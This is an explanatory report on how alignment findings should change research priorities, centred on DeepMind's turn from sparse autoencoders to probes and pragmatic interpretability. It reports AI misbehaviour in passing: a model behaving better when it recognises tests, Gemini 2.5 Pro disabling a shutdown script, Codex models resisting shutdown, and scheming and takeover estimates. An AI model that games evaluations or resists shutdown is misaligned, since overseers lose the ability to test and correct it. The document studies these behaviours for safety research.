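# How findings in AI alignment should change research priorities, and whether they do

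## What it means for a research priority to depend on a finding

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Researchers disagree about how to do this. Some try to read a model's internal computations, some train models to judge the work of other models, and some search for inputs that defeat a model's safety training. Each group has its own reasons for expecting its work to matter. The field cannot fully pursue every line of work, so people decide, openly or by default, how many researchers and how much money each one gets. Experimental results should inform those decisions, and explaining how takes a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

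### Agendas, findings and conditional priorities

An agenda is a line of research with a shared method and a shared account of how it would make AI safer. The account matters as much as the method, because a finding usually bears on one step of it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, gives each agenda's account under the heading "theory of change". In its entry for "pragmatic interpretability", researchers use lightweight tools such as probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) and steering (altering those activations to change behaviour). They test the tools on proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real aim, to develop monitors that could catch, for instance, a model's hidden goals. If an experiment showed that good scores on the proxy task did not go with success at catching hidden goals,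 the step from proxy tasks to monitors would fail, even if every probe worked as built.

The survey defines an agenda more loosely. According to its *Methodology*, work can be grouped into an agenda by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". That yields about 70 agendas, from Anthropic's tightly organised work on circuits inside models to "iterative alignment", a huge body of work without a leader. Nobody can close an agenda like iterative alignment, which shrinks only if many people separately choose to do something else. The survey team also redraws its categories each year, so an agenda that seems to grow between editions may only have been relabelled.

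A finding is a publicly reported result that makes a claim underlying a research agenda more or less likely to be true. The result is distinct from the claim. Suppose experimenters plant lies in a model's answers and measure that a lie detector misses a third of them. Concluding that no detector of this kind could catch a deceptive model requires several more assumptions, and most disputes about priorities are about those assumptions.

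A conditional priority is a statement, best made in advance, that a given result should raise or lower the effort spent on a given agenda. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives a very broad example: clear evidence that alignment is a problem on the scale of the Apollo programme would be a reason to fund far more research, while evidence that it is close to impossible would be a reason to pause AI development. In *How will we update about scheming*, subtitled "A quantitative description of how I expect to change my mind," Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a 25 per cent or so chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming, meaning that they would seek power and plot against their creators. He then asked how much of that uncertainty future evidence would remove. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which argues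 that the usual way of training ever more powerful AI agents would eventually lead to an AI takeover, has an appendix on what could change her mind.

These statements concern AI risk as a whole. A statement about a single research agenda can be narrower and easier to check. For example, a team might commit to moving half its members to other work if its method has not beaten a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests by a certain date. The team would write this down beforehand because, once the results are in, people can pick the interpretation that suits them.

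### Four ways a result can bear on an agenda

A finding bears most directly on the method it tests, by showing that the method works or fails. Researchers work with today's models and proxy tasks, so a success may not carry over to the systems that matter. They also test one version of a method at a time, so a failure may be due to that version rather than the method itself. One negative result for a young method is therefore weak evidence against it, much weaker than a tenth negative result for a mature one.

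Other results bear on whether the problem is real. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, says he used to see a 5 to 10 per cent chance that training a model purely to predict would produce a misaligned agent. Models trained that way have since grown much larger and remained predictors, and he now puts the chance at 1 to 5 per cent. A technique for preventing that specific failure is therefore less valuable than it was, however well it works.

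Researchers can also try to create model organisms, which are models that show a feared behaviour. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, uses a scale of realism for these experiments from Hubinger and colleagues. At the lowest level, a model is merely capable of the behaviour. At the second, experimenters can induce it in special circumstances. At the third, it appears under normal training, and at the highest, it appears under training designed to discourage it. A result near the bottom of the scale shows that the problem is possible but not how common it would be, so it justifies further study more readily than a large programme of countermeasures. Carlsmith expects that failure to produce the behaviour will often be informative too, which seems right provided the experimenters tried hard.

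An agenda can also come to deserve fewer people while its methods work as well as they always did, because another technique does the same job better with fewer resources. Pragmatic interpretability rests on this kind of judgement, since its followers prefer probes and steering to completely reverse-engineering a model. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Both methods have to be tested on the same task with similar effort, and they have to be substitutes. A classifier for one known property, for example, does not replace a tool for finding properties that nobody has thought of.

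Then there are results that make a problem easier or harder to make progress on. Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved*, lists areas of alignment research where progress has become measurable. One of them is scalable oversight, the search for ways to let a weaker overseer judge or train a stronger system, where researchers can now score a method by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model it closes. A usable score lets researchers compare many ideas quickly, and it lets them hand part of the work to machines. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed methods that significantly reduced ten known alignment failures. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse on the same benchmarks. (Eight hours is short for research, and the comparison is silent on what the same people would do in a month.)

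A result like that doesn't clearly raise or lower the priority of work on well-characterised failures. It makes such work cheaper, which is a reason to do more of it. But it also suggests that an extra human researcher adds less there, especially since starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their performance. It might make sense to give an agenda more computing time while moving people off it, so a recommendation to raise its priority is incomplete if it doesn't specify which resource.

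A single finding can affect priorities in more than one of these ways, and in opposite directions. An earlier list of crucial questions by Convergence Analysis, a research group, includes the question of how far one can infer from failures so far that AI safety is a hard problem. If this inference is sound, a failed method is a reason to devote fewer resources to that method and perhaps more to AI safety as a whole.

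### What a result is worth before anyone has it

The tools for reasoning about this come from decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Ronald Howard objected that Claude Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities. By that measure, news that you have lost all your money on the stock market carries as much information as news that you are having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely. Howard wanted a measure that also accounted for the consequences, so he defined the value of information as the gain in expected profit from learning something before a decision instead of after it.

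Suppose a research staff can work on one of two agendas. Agenda A is worth 10 if its method is viable and 0 otherwise, and the chance that it is viable is 0.4. Agenda B is worth 3 for certain. A's expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, more than B's 3, so without further evidence the staff should work on A.

Now suppose someone can test A's method. The test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the method is viable and 0.3 if it is not. The total probability of a positive result is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5. The method is viable in 0.32 of that 0.5, so a positive result raises the chance of viability from 0.4 to 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. A negative result lowers it to 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16.

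| State of knowledge | Probability of this result | Chance that A is viable | Expected value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | – | 0.40 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| After a positive result | 0.5 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| After a negative result | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The two later values average to the earlier one: 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 4.0. This always holds for a consistent reasoner, and it limits how anyone can expect future evidence to change their estimates. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that you should never think it more than 50 per cent likely that your confidence in something will later double. Similarly, researchers who expect every possible result to strengthen the case for their agenda have made a mistake, because their estimate should already be higher.

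What is the test worth? If it comes out positive, the staff stay with A and can expect 6.4. If it comes out negative, they move to B and get 3. The average is 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.7, against 4.0 without the test, so the test is worth 0.7. If they stay with A whatever happens, the average is 4.0 and the test is worth nothing, however rigorous it was and however many people read the paper. If they move after a negative result with probability q, the test is worth 0.7q. (Moving has costs of its own, and these would lower the figure.)

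Health economists had to account for q long ago. A new trial has value only if doctors change what they prescribe, and traditional methods assumed that this change would be full and immediate. Heggie, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, review 42 studies that include implementation in the economic evaluation of treatments. The most influential approach, by Fenwick and colleagues, compares the gain from better information with the gain from better uptake of existing information. The same comparison can be made for agendas A and B. A perfect test, which reveals for certain whether A is viable, would be worth 1.8 if staff always respond and 1.8q otherwise. If q is 0.3, the existing test is worth 0.21. Replacing it with a perfect test raises the value to 0.54, while getting people to act on the existing test every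 time raises it to 0.70. In a field that responds slowly to results, making decisions more responsive can be worth more than running better experiments. Later work in health economics treats uptake as a curve over time, which is closer to how researchers change direction.

Howard used the perfect test, which he pictured as a clairvoyant, to set an upper limit on what any real experiment can be worth. That limit can be low even when the uncertainty is large, so resolving the uncertainty may not be worth the money. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its costs, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its best bid brings an expected profit of 27/96, and learning the exact cost beforehand would add only 1/96, because the knowledge would seldom change the bid by much.

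The test's value also depends on the starting chance of viability. With the same test and payoffs, A stays ahead of B even after a negative result if that chance is above 0.6, and stays behind even after a positive result if it is below about 0.14. In either case the test cannot change the decision, so it has no value. Its value is highest at 0.3, where A and B are level before the test. *Rounding up the usual suspects*, an article on confirmation bias in epidemiology, similarly argues that studies are often most useful when the hypothesis is moderately likely beforehand, because readers dismiss a surprising confirmation of an unlikely one as a false positive. The same alignment experiment can therefore be decisive for one funder and useless to another who started with a different estimate, even if both are reasonable.

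The four routes correspond to different numbers in the example. Evidence about the method changes A's chance of success, which is 0.4. Evidence about the problem changes A's prize, which is 10. If the danger that A guards against is half as likely as first thought, the prize falls to 5 and A's expected value falls to 2, below B's, even though the method is unchanged. A better rival changes the 3, which is B's expected value. Tractability changes how much of the prize a team of a given size can hope to secure.

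A low expected value is a reason to stop relying on a method, but testing it again may still be worthwhile. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which advises people who run clinical trials, gives the example of participant leaflets improved by user-testing. On the evidence of two randomised studies, adopting these leaflets would lose about 20 participants per thousand, and there is a 67 per cent chance that they do not help. Because they might still help, further research on them is worth about 11 participants per thousand, well above the median of 3.7 for strategies of this kind. The same is true of Agenda A, on a smaller scale. After one negative result, a second independent test of the same quality would still be worth 0.14, even though the staff should by then be working on B.

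Nobody has figures this good for alignment agendas. The numbers 10 and 3 are invented, and most replacements would be too. The calculation holds only if the model behind it is complete and unbiased, as *Value of information* points out, and people predict the results of their research badly early in an inquiry. An agenda may also produce something useful that nobody had listed as a payoff. The reasoning still applies without precise numbers. A finding has value through the decisions it changes, and one can ask which decisions those are before the finding arrives.

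### Karnofsky's question

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought this way of thinking to alignment in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022). He asked which experiments could provide important evidence about how hard alignment is likely to be. He described most alignment research differently, as people pushing forward a particular line of work and following their intuitions about what is worth doing. He wanted to compare these lines of work in order to change where talent and money go.

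He also said that funders should pay for the experiments if they were feasible, even at considerable cost. If today's models were too weak for them, forecasters should predict the results, which would require questions precise enough for Howard's clairvoyant to answer. The results would then guide how large sums were spent. Good arguments that alignment is very hard would justify spending on persuasion and on cooperation between the parties developing AI, while good arguments that it is not would justify helping the countries and laboratories most likely to use the technology wisely to develop it sooner. He assigned the question a high value of information because these responses are almost opposites.

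Precise questions proved hard to write. When a reader asked for some, Karnofsky replied that he had none ready, but suggested that questions about warning signs might work, such as whether an AI system will steal at least $10 million. Another reader, who was considering grants for this kind of research, wrote six months after publication that he had met many people who supported it but few who had put substantial effort into it.

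The difficulty of alignment is still an open question. *How difficult is AI alignment* observed that there was no consensus and that developers had to choose their techniques anyway. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) is more pessimistic, based on work on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, though it concedes that typical users would see fewer of these problems. The two sides disagree partly about which uses of a model should count as the test. If they had settled that in advance, the same observations would have brought their views closer together.

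There are three questions to answer about a single finding. The first is what was measured, as distinct from the claim people base on it. The second is which agenda the finding should change, by which of the four routes, and how strongly. The third is who changed projects in response. This last question requires an estimate of q and is the hardest to answer from public evidence, because people leave projects for many reasons and seldom publish them.

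## Sparse autoencoders: negative results and Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that represent a model's internal activations using a few features from a large set. In 2025 it tried them on a practical task, got a disappointing result and announced that it would mostly work on other things. Researchers rarely publish their reasons for leaving a line of work, but the team explained how much weight it gave to each piece of evidence, so outsiders can judge whether the findings justified the decision.

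### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, few of which stand for a single concept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's researchers found some neurons with a clear meaning, but that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model has more concepts than neurons and so stores each concept as a direction (a pattern across many neurons) that overlaps with others. Because only a few concepts matter at any point in a text, it might be possible to separate the overlapping patterns.

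An SAE attempts this in two steps. An encoder turns the activations, a vector x, into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. Each feature has its own direction, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise

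‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large amount of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. Some newer types drop the second term and limit the number of active features directly. In one of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, about 160 of 73,728 features are active at a time.

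This objective doesn't require a feature to mean anything to people or to match a concept the model uses. Researchers hoped that sparsity would lead to both. To interpret a feature, they look at the texts that activate it most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common.

Early on, according to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". When its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They then began tracing circuits, chains of features that show steps in the model's reasoning, such as those from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

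Much seemed to depend on SAEs because translating any activation into a short list of named concepts would make it easier to detect lies, remove dangerous knowledge, steer a model or follow its reasoning. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives that hope as the team's reason for entering the field.

Progress on SAEs was hard to measure because there is no list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with. Teams mostly tried to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but DeepMind's researchers later admitted that they did not know how to interpret that number. Zero error would be wonderful, but it is unclear what one can do with an SAE whose error is only somewhat lower than the last one's.

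### The test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to support ambitious goals, they should already make possible something that is hard to do without them. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak. A prompt counted as harmful based on what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused.

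The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. The probe learns from labelled examples and the SAE learns without labels, so the team didn't expect SAEs to outperform it on prompts like those in the training data. They expected SAEs to do better out of distribution, on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, which should be less likely for a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features.

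The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The team wrapped some harmful requests in one of four jailbreaks, such as a role-play scenario. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making requests innocent. The model was Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, and the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, the team's public release.

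The main score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Failed to fit even the training prompts | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
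| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the activations | About 0.05 lower than on the activations |

The third row contradicts the team's prediction. The sparse probes did well on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones, while the linear probe with all its weights lost almost none. The gap was modest in absolute terms, and Smith and colleagues describe it as generally small when the sparse probes used five or more features. But a linear probe takes far less compute, so an SAE that only comes close to matching it does not justify the extra compute.

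The fourth row is evidence that an SAE discards relevant information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations performs almost as well on familiar prompts as one trained on the original activations, but noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts.

The original SAEs had been trained on general text, so the team fine-tuned them on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap. The team also tried training SAEs from scratch on chat data and resetting some of the features, but found little difference between these variants.

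SAEs did help with cleaning the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such giveaways before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the table may understate what SAEs contributed. A simpler check might have worked equally well, since Kantamneni and colleagues, who were studying SAE probes at the same time, found similar flaws by looking at the texts a linear probe scored highest.

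What the failure shows about SAEs depends on its cause. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would detect it poorly. Or the concepts may exist, but the SAEs learned them poorly or missed some. SAEs may also represent accidental patterns as sparsely as real ones, in which case sparsity wouldn't prevent a classifier from relying on the accidental ones. Better training might fix the second problem but not the first. Smith and colleagues guess that several causes contributed, and they say they are now unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The test is therefore weaker evidence about SAEs in general than it first appears, but it still supports using a linear probe to detect harmful intent.

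Later work favours the second explanation, at least in part. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses artificial activations built from known features. Every concept is a single direction by construction, so complicated concepts can't explain the SAEs' lower scores. On the 4,096 most common features, linear probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. The best SAE reached about 0.88. Some advantage for probes is unsurprising, since they had labels.

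### Other tests and what they added up to

Smith and colleagues called their result disheartening but said it was not enough to justify a change of direction. They also had several other projects to consider.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a wide range of datasets. SAE probes rarely did better. The exceptions were mainly cases where many of the training labels were wrong, and possibly cases where data were scarce. Anthropic researchers had found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach could beat a probe that reads only one position in the text, but did not systematically beat one that learns which positions to attend to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey,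 takes this as direct evidence that the choice of baseline matters. It also warns against treating positive and negative SAE studies as contradictory, because they differ in the features, the classifier and the way they combine information across a prompt.

Wu and colleagues also reported that even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did on a benchmark called AxBench. This result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply paper whose title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Farrell and colleagues got poor results when they used SAEs for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Apollo Research found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

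SAEs had some successes. Karvonen and colleagues used them to beat fair baselines, but with simple concepts that an SAE can probably capture easily, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern programmers use for searching text). Later, Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs better for detecting personal information, except on English-only data.

The team reasoned that no single failure meant much, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs. But it also thought that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it should not have been so hard to find convincing cases where they beat the alternatives. This seems right, because many people were looking for such cases and had a strong incentive to publish one.

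Weak negative results can add up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone starts with a 50 per cent chance that SAEs are a big step forward, and that each negative result is one and a half times as likely if they are not. One such result lowers the chance to 40 per cent, and four independent ones lower it to about 16 per cent. The actual results weren't fully independent, though. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote both the harmful-intent study and the Kantamneni study, and both studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs. If those SAEs share a fixable fault, the two results count for less than two independent ones. The steering and unlearning results therefore matter more, because they test other uses.

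By its own account, the team had made a prediction but had not stated a conditional priority, since it had not named a result that would make it stop. It saw a good result as a sign that SAEs deserved more refinement, and thought a bad one would at least provide a benchmark for future SAEs. The team deserves credit for changing direction anyway, but outsiders cannot tell how many negative results it would have tolerated.

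Evidence published since then mostly supports the team's doubts about how the field measured progress. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none. Because recovery varied so much with the type of SAE and the frequency of the features, these percentages can't be applied to SAEs in general. They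 do show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features.

A second experiment, on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against the trained SAEs' 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model.

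Directions kept "close" to their starting points could still move substantially. The rule required a cosine similarity of only 0.8, which leaves room for a component of length 0.6 (out of 1) in a new direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, but single-feature probing could still match the trained SAE, at 0.70. Learning does improve the standard scores, then, but some of them improve very little. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and their evidence supports no more than that.

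### What went down and what went up

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, especially attempts to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They did not call SAEs useless, and they still wanted some people to study why SAEs fail and whether the failures can be fixed. They said they might return to this research if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

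The tests gave direct evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and also showed that linear probes, which need less compute, did better. The second finding is not a reason to move away from SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, because linear probes need labelled examples and so cannot replace SAEs for that purpose.

Linear probes became a higher priority. They had done better than the team expected, and it suggested using them to monitor advanced models with little compute. The team also planned to work on model diffing (comparing two versions of a model to find what changed), model organisms of deception, and models that write out their reasoning before answering.

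*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed Google's use of such probes in Gemini, and several of the researchers had also worked on the SAE study. The paper also shows the limits of the near-perfect scores of 2025. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where a harmful passage can be a small part of the text, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much.

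To fix this, the researchers changed how the probe combines information across the text. One design uses the highest-scoring position instead of an average, so harmless text cannot dilute the signal. They also let the probe handle clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Using the language model about 8 per cent of the time gave a lower error rate than using only the probe or only the language model, although the margins of error were wide. None of these changes significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

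Model diffing also made progress. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, including Nanda, found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations, from which simple tools can identify the subject. This is encouraging for the method, but many model organisms are made with this kind of narrow training. If that makes them unusually easy to read, success with them may not carry over to a model that picked up a hidden goal in ordinary training.

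Josh Engels, another member of the team, lists posts that continue in the same direction. One reports that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting behavioural differences between two models.

### The pragmatic programme

By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had turned this experience into a general programme called pragmatic interpretability, which it contrasts with the ambitious goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. Researchers first choose a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. They then find a proxy task on current models and try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. The team still welcomes exploratory work but aims to check after about two weeks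 whether it is worth continuing.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda illustrates the approach with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A small team led by Jack Lindsey identified a direction in the model's activations that was associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, measured misalignment rose to roughly 8 per cent.

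The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not do better. DeepMind's researchers say they would have predicted a year earlier that SAEs would help with an abstract concept like this one. The example is therefore evidence against SAEs as well as for simple methods.

The 8 per cent figure may be misleading, because the subtracted direction might have contained other concepts, so that removing it caused misbehaviour instead of revealing it. DeepMind's researchers mention this possibility in a footnote and doubt that it happened here. They also think today's alignment tests are contrived, and say their case for the programme rests on many projects rather than this one.

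A second example needed no access to the model's internals at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.)

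The team acknowledges that success on a proxy task may not mean progress on the real goal. A lie detector that only picks up explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends repeatedly testing whether the proxy still tracks the real goal, but this is hard when that goal concerns models that do not exist yet.

Lindsey, who supplied the best-known example, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. The Sonnet project began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing that it was in real use, and no proxy task led them to that question. DeepMind's researchers accept this and attribute it to his team's good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. They may be right, but the project's origin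 still weakens it as an argument for starting from proxy tasks.

### The case for ambitious interpretability

DeepMind's programme lowers the priority of both SAEs and understanding neural networks. Someone could accept the first decision and reject the second, because negative results about SAEs are not necessarily negative results about understanding neural networks.

Defenders of the ambitious goal worry most about cases where behaviour doesn't reveal a model's intentions, because a scheming model and a well-meaning one may act identically in every test. Simple tools offer scattered clues about which kind it is, whereas an explanation of the mechanism could settle the question. Defenders also expect future systems to differ greatly from today's. People who know why an alignment technique works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working than people who rely on a steering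 vector without knowing why it works.

They also dispute the claim that ambitious work has no feedback. Researchers can measure how small an explanation is and how much of the model's behaviour survives when they remove everything outside it. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures, so there is plenty of room to improve. OpenAI researchers have trained small models in which most connections are zero. About six components can explain a behaviour in these models, whereas a comparable explanation in 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. But these are new models built to be easy to understand, and the method does not yet explain the large models that people use.

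Critics reply that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Networks also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret. And if "full understanding" comes to mean only better answers to specific questions, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic programme.

Amodei made the most optimistic case. He compared the goal to a brain scan that could find a wide range of problems in a model, including deception and power-seeking, and he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years. He wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" and aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. His evidence included an exercise in which one team hid a flaw in a model and several other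 teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

DeepMind's researchers admired an exercise of this kind but pointed out that the investigators had access to training data containing some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of the data. The objection is fair, because investigators can't count on finding such documents when a model has developed a hidden goal by itself.

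Others object to DeepMind's whole way of choosing projects. In the discussion under its programme, one critic argued that important breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to write one in advance. A defender replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it thinks an additional researcher should probably do something more practical, because so many people already prefer open-ended work. It admits that it cannot easily tell how many people already work on ambitious reverse-engineering.

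Much of the disagreement is about how much time there is. DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility of very advanced AI within two to five. If dangerous systems arrive that soon and resemble current ones, partial understanding and monitors that take little compute are very useful. With more time, or a very different kind of AI, the case for deeper work is stronger. Probing experiments can't determine how soon dangerous systems will arrive or how closely they will resemble current ones.

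Garriga-Alonso defends SAEs more directly in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calling the turn against them an overcorrection. He also co-authored *SynthSAEBench*, so he knows the negative results well.

The best argument for SAEs is that they help researchers discover things. Researchers have used them to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and steering with those features made a model hallucinate answers or decline to answer easy questions. Others have used SAEs to uncover a model's hidden goal or, with a related tool, to see a model planning ahead. Smith, the first author of the negative study, later helped supervise a project that uses SAEs to analyse text, for example to find differences between datasets. DeepMind thinks SAEs are powerful when you don't know what you are looking for, but that once you do,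 you are better off building a dataset for it.

### What the laboratories did with SAEs afterwards

DeepMind continued to make SAEs. On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after publishing its pragmatic programme, it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs and related tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models. It believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. To build the collection, DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's post for other researchers, also says that fundamental research on such tools remains a low priority.

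The two are compatible because the team had moved researchers away from inventing better SAEs but still used a great deal of computing time on SAEs for other people to use. The accompanying technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), explains that the release responded to a surge of work that used SAEs to study models. So DeepMind's decision did not mean that the field had lost interest, and its release made it easier for others to continue.

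How much OpenAI still relied on SAEs in 2026 is unclear. Its researchers trained SAEs on GPT-4 and later used SAEs trained on GPT-4o to find persona features linked to broad misbehaviour. The sparse models described above are a different approach to interpretability.

Anthropic kept using SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic's researchers typically find a worrying transcript, look for the features active in it, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace the model's reasoning. They also call the process "unwieldy". A standard SAE analyses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other irrelevant matters.

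Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one example, where the model had answered a number puzzle wrongly, the ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. The new features were worse at picking out a particular turn from a set of ten, with 74 per cent correct against 95 per cent. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. They show one kind of SAE improving on another for a certain purpose, which is useful to a team already committed to SAEs. DeepMind's objection was about simpler methods, and answering it would require comparing these features with what a language model finds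 by reading the transcript.

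## Emergent misalignment and the growth of work on generalization and personas

In February 2025, another group of researchers reported that a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, writing insecure code, began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment, and it surprised even specialists. Unlike the negative results on sparse autoencoders, it was evidence about a problem rather than a method. Much research followed on how models generalize, meaning how they behave in situations their training did not cover, and on personas, the bundles of correlated traits that a model can take on.

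### The insecure-code experiment

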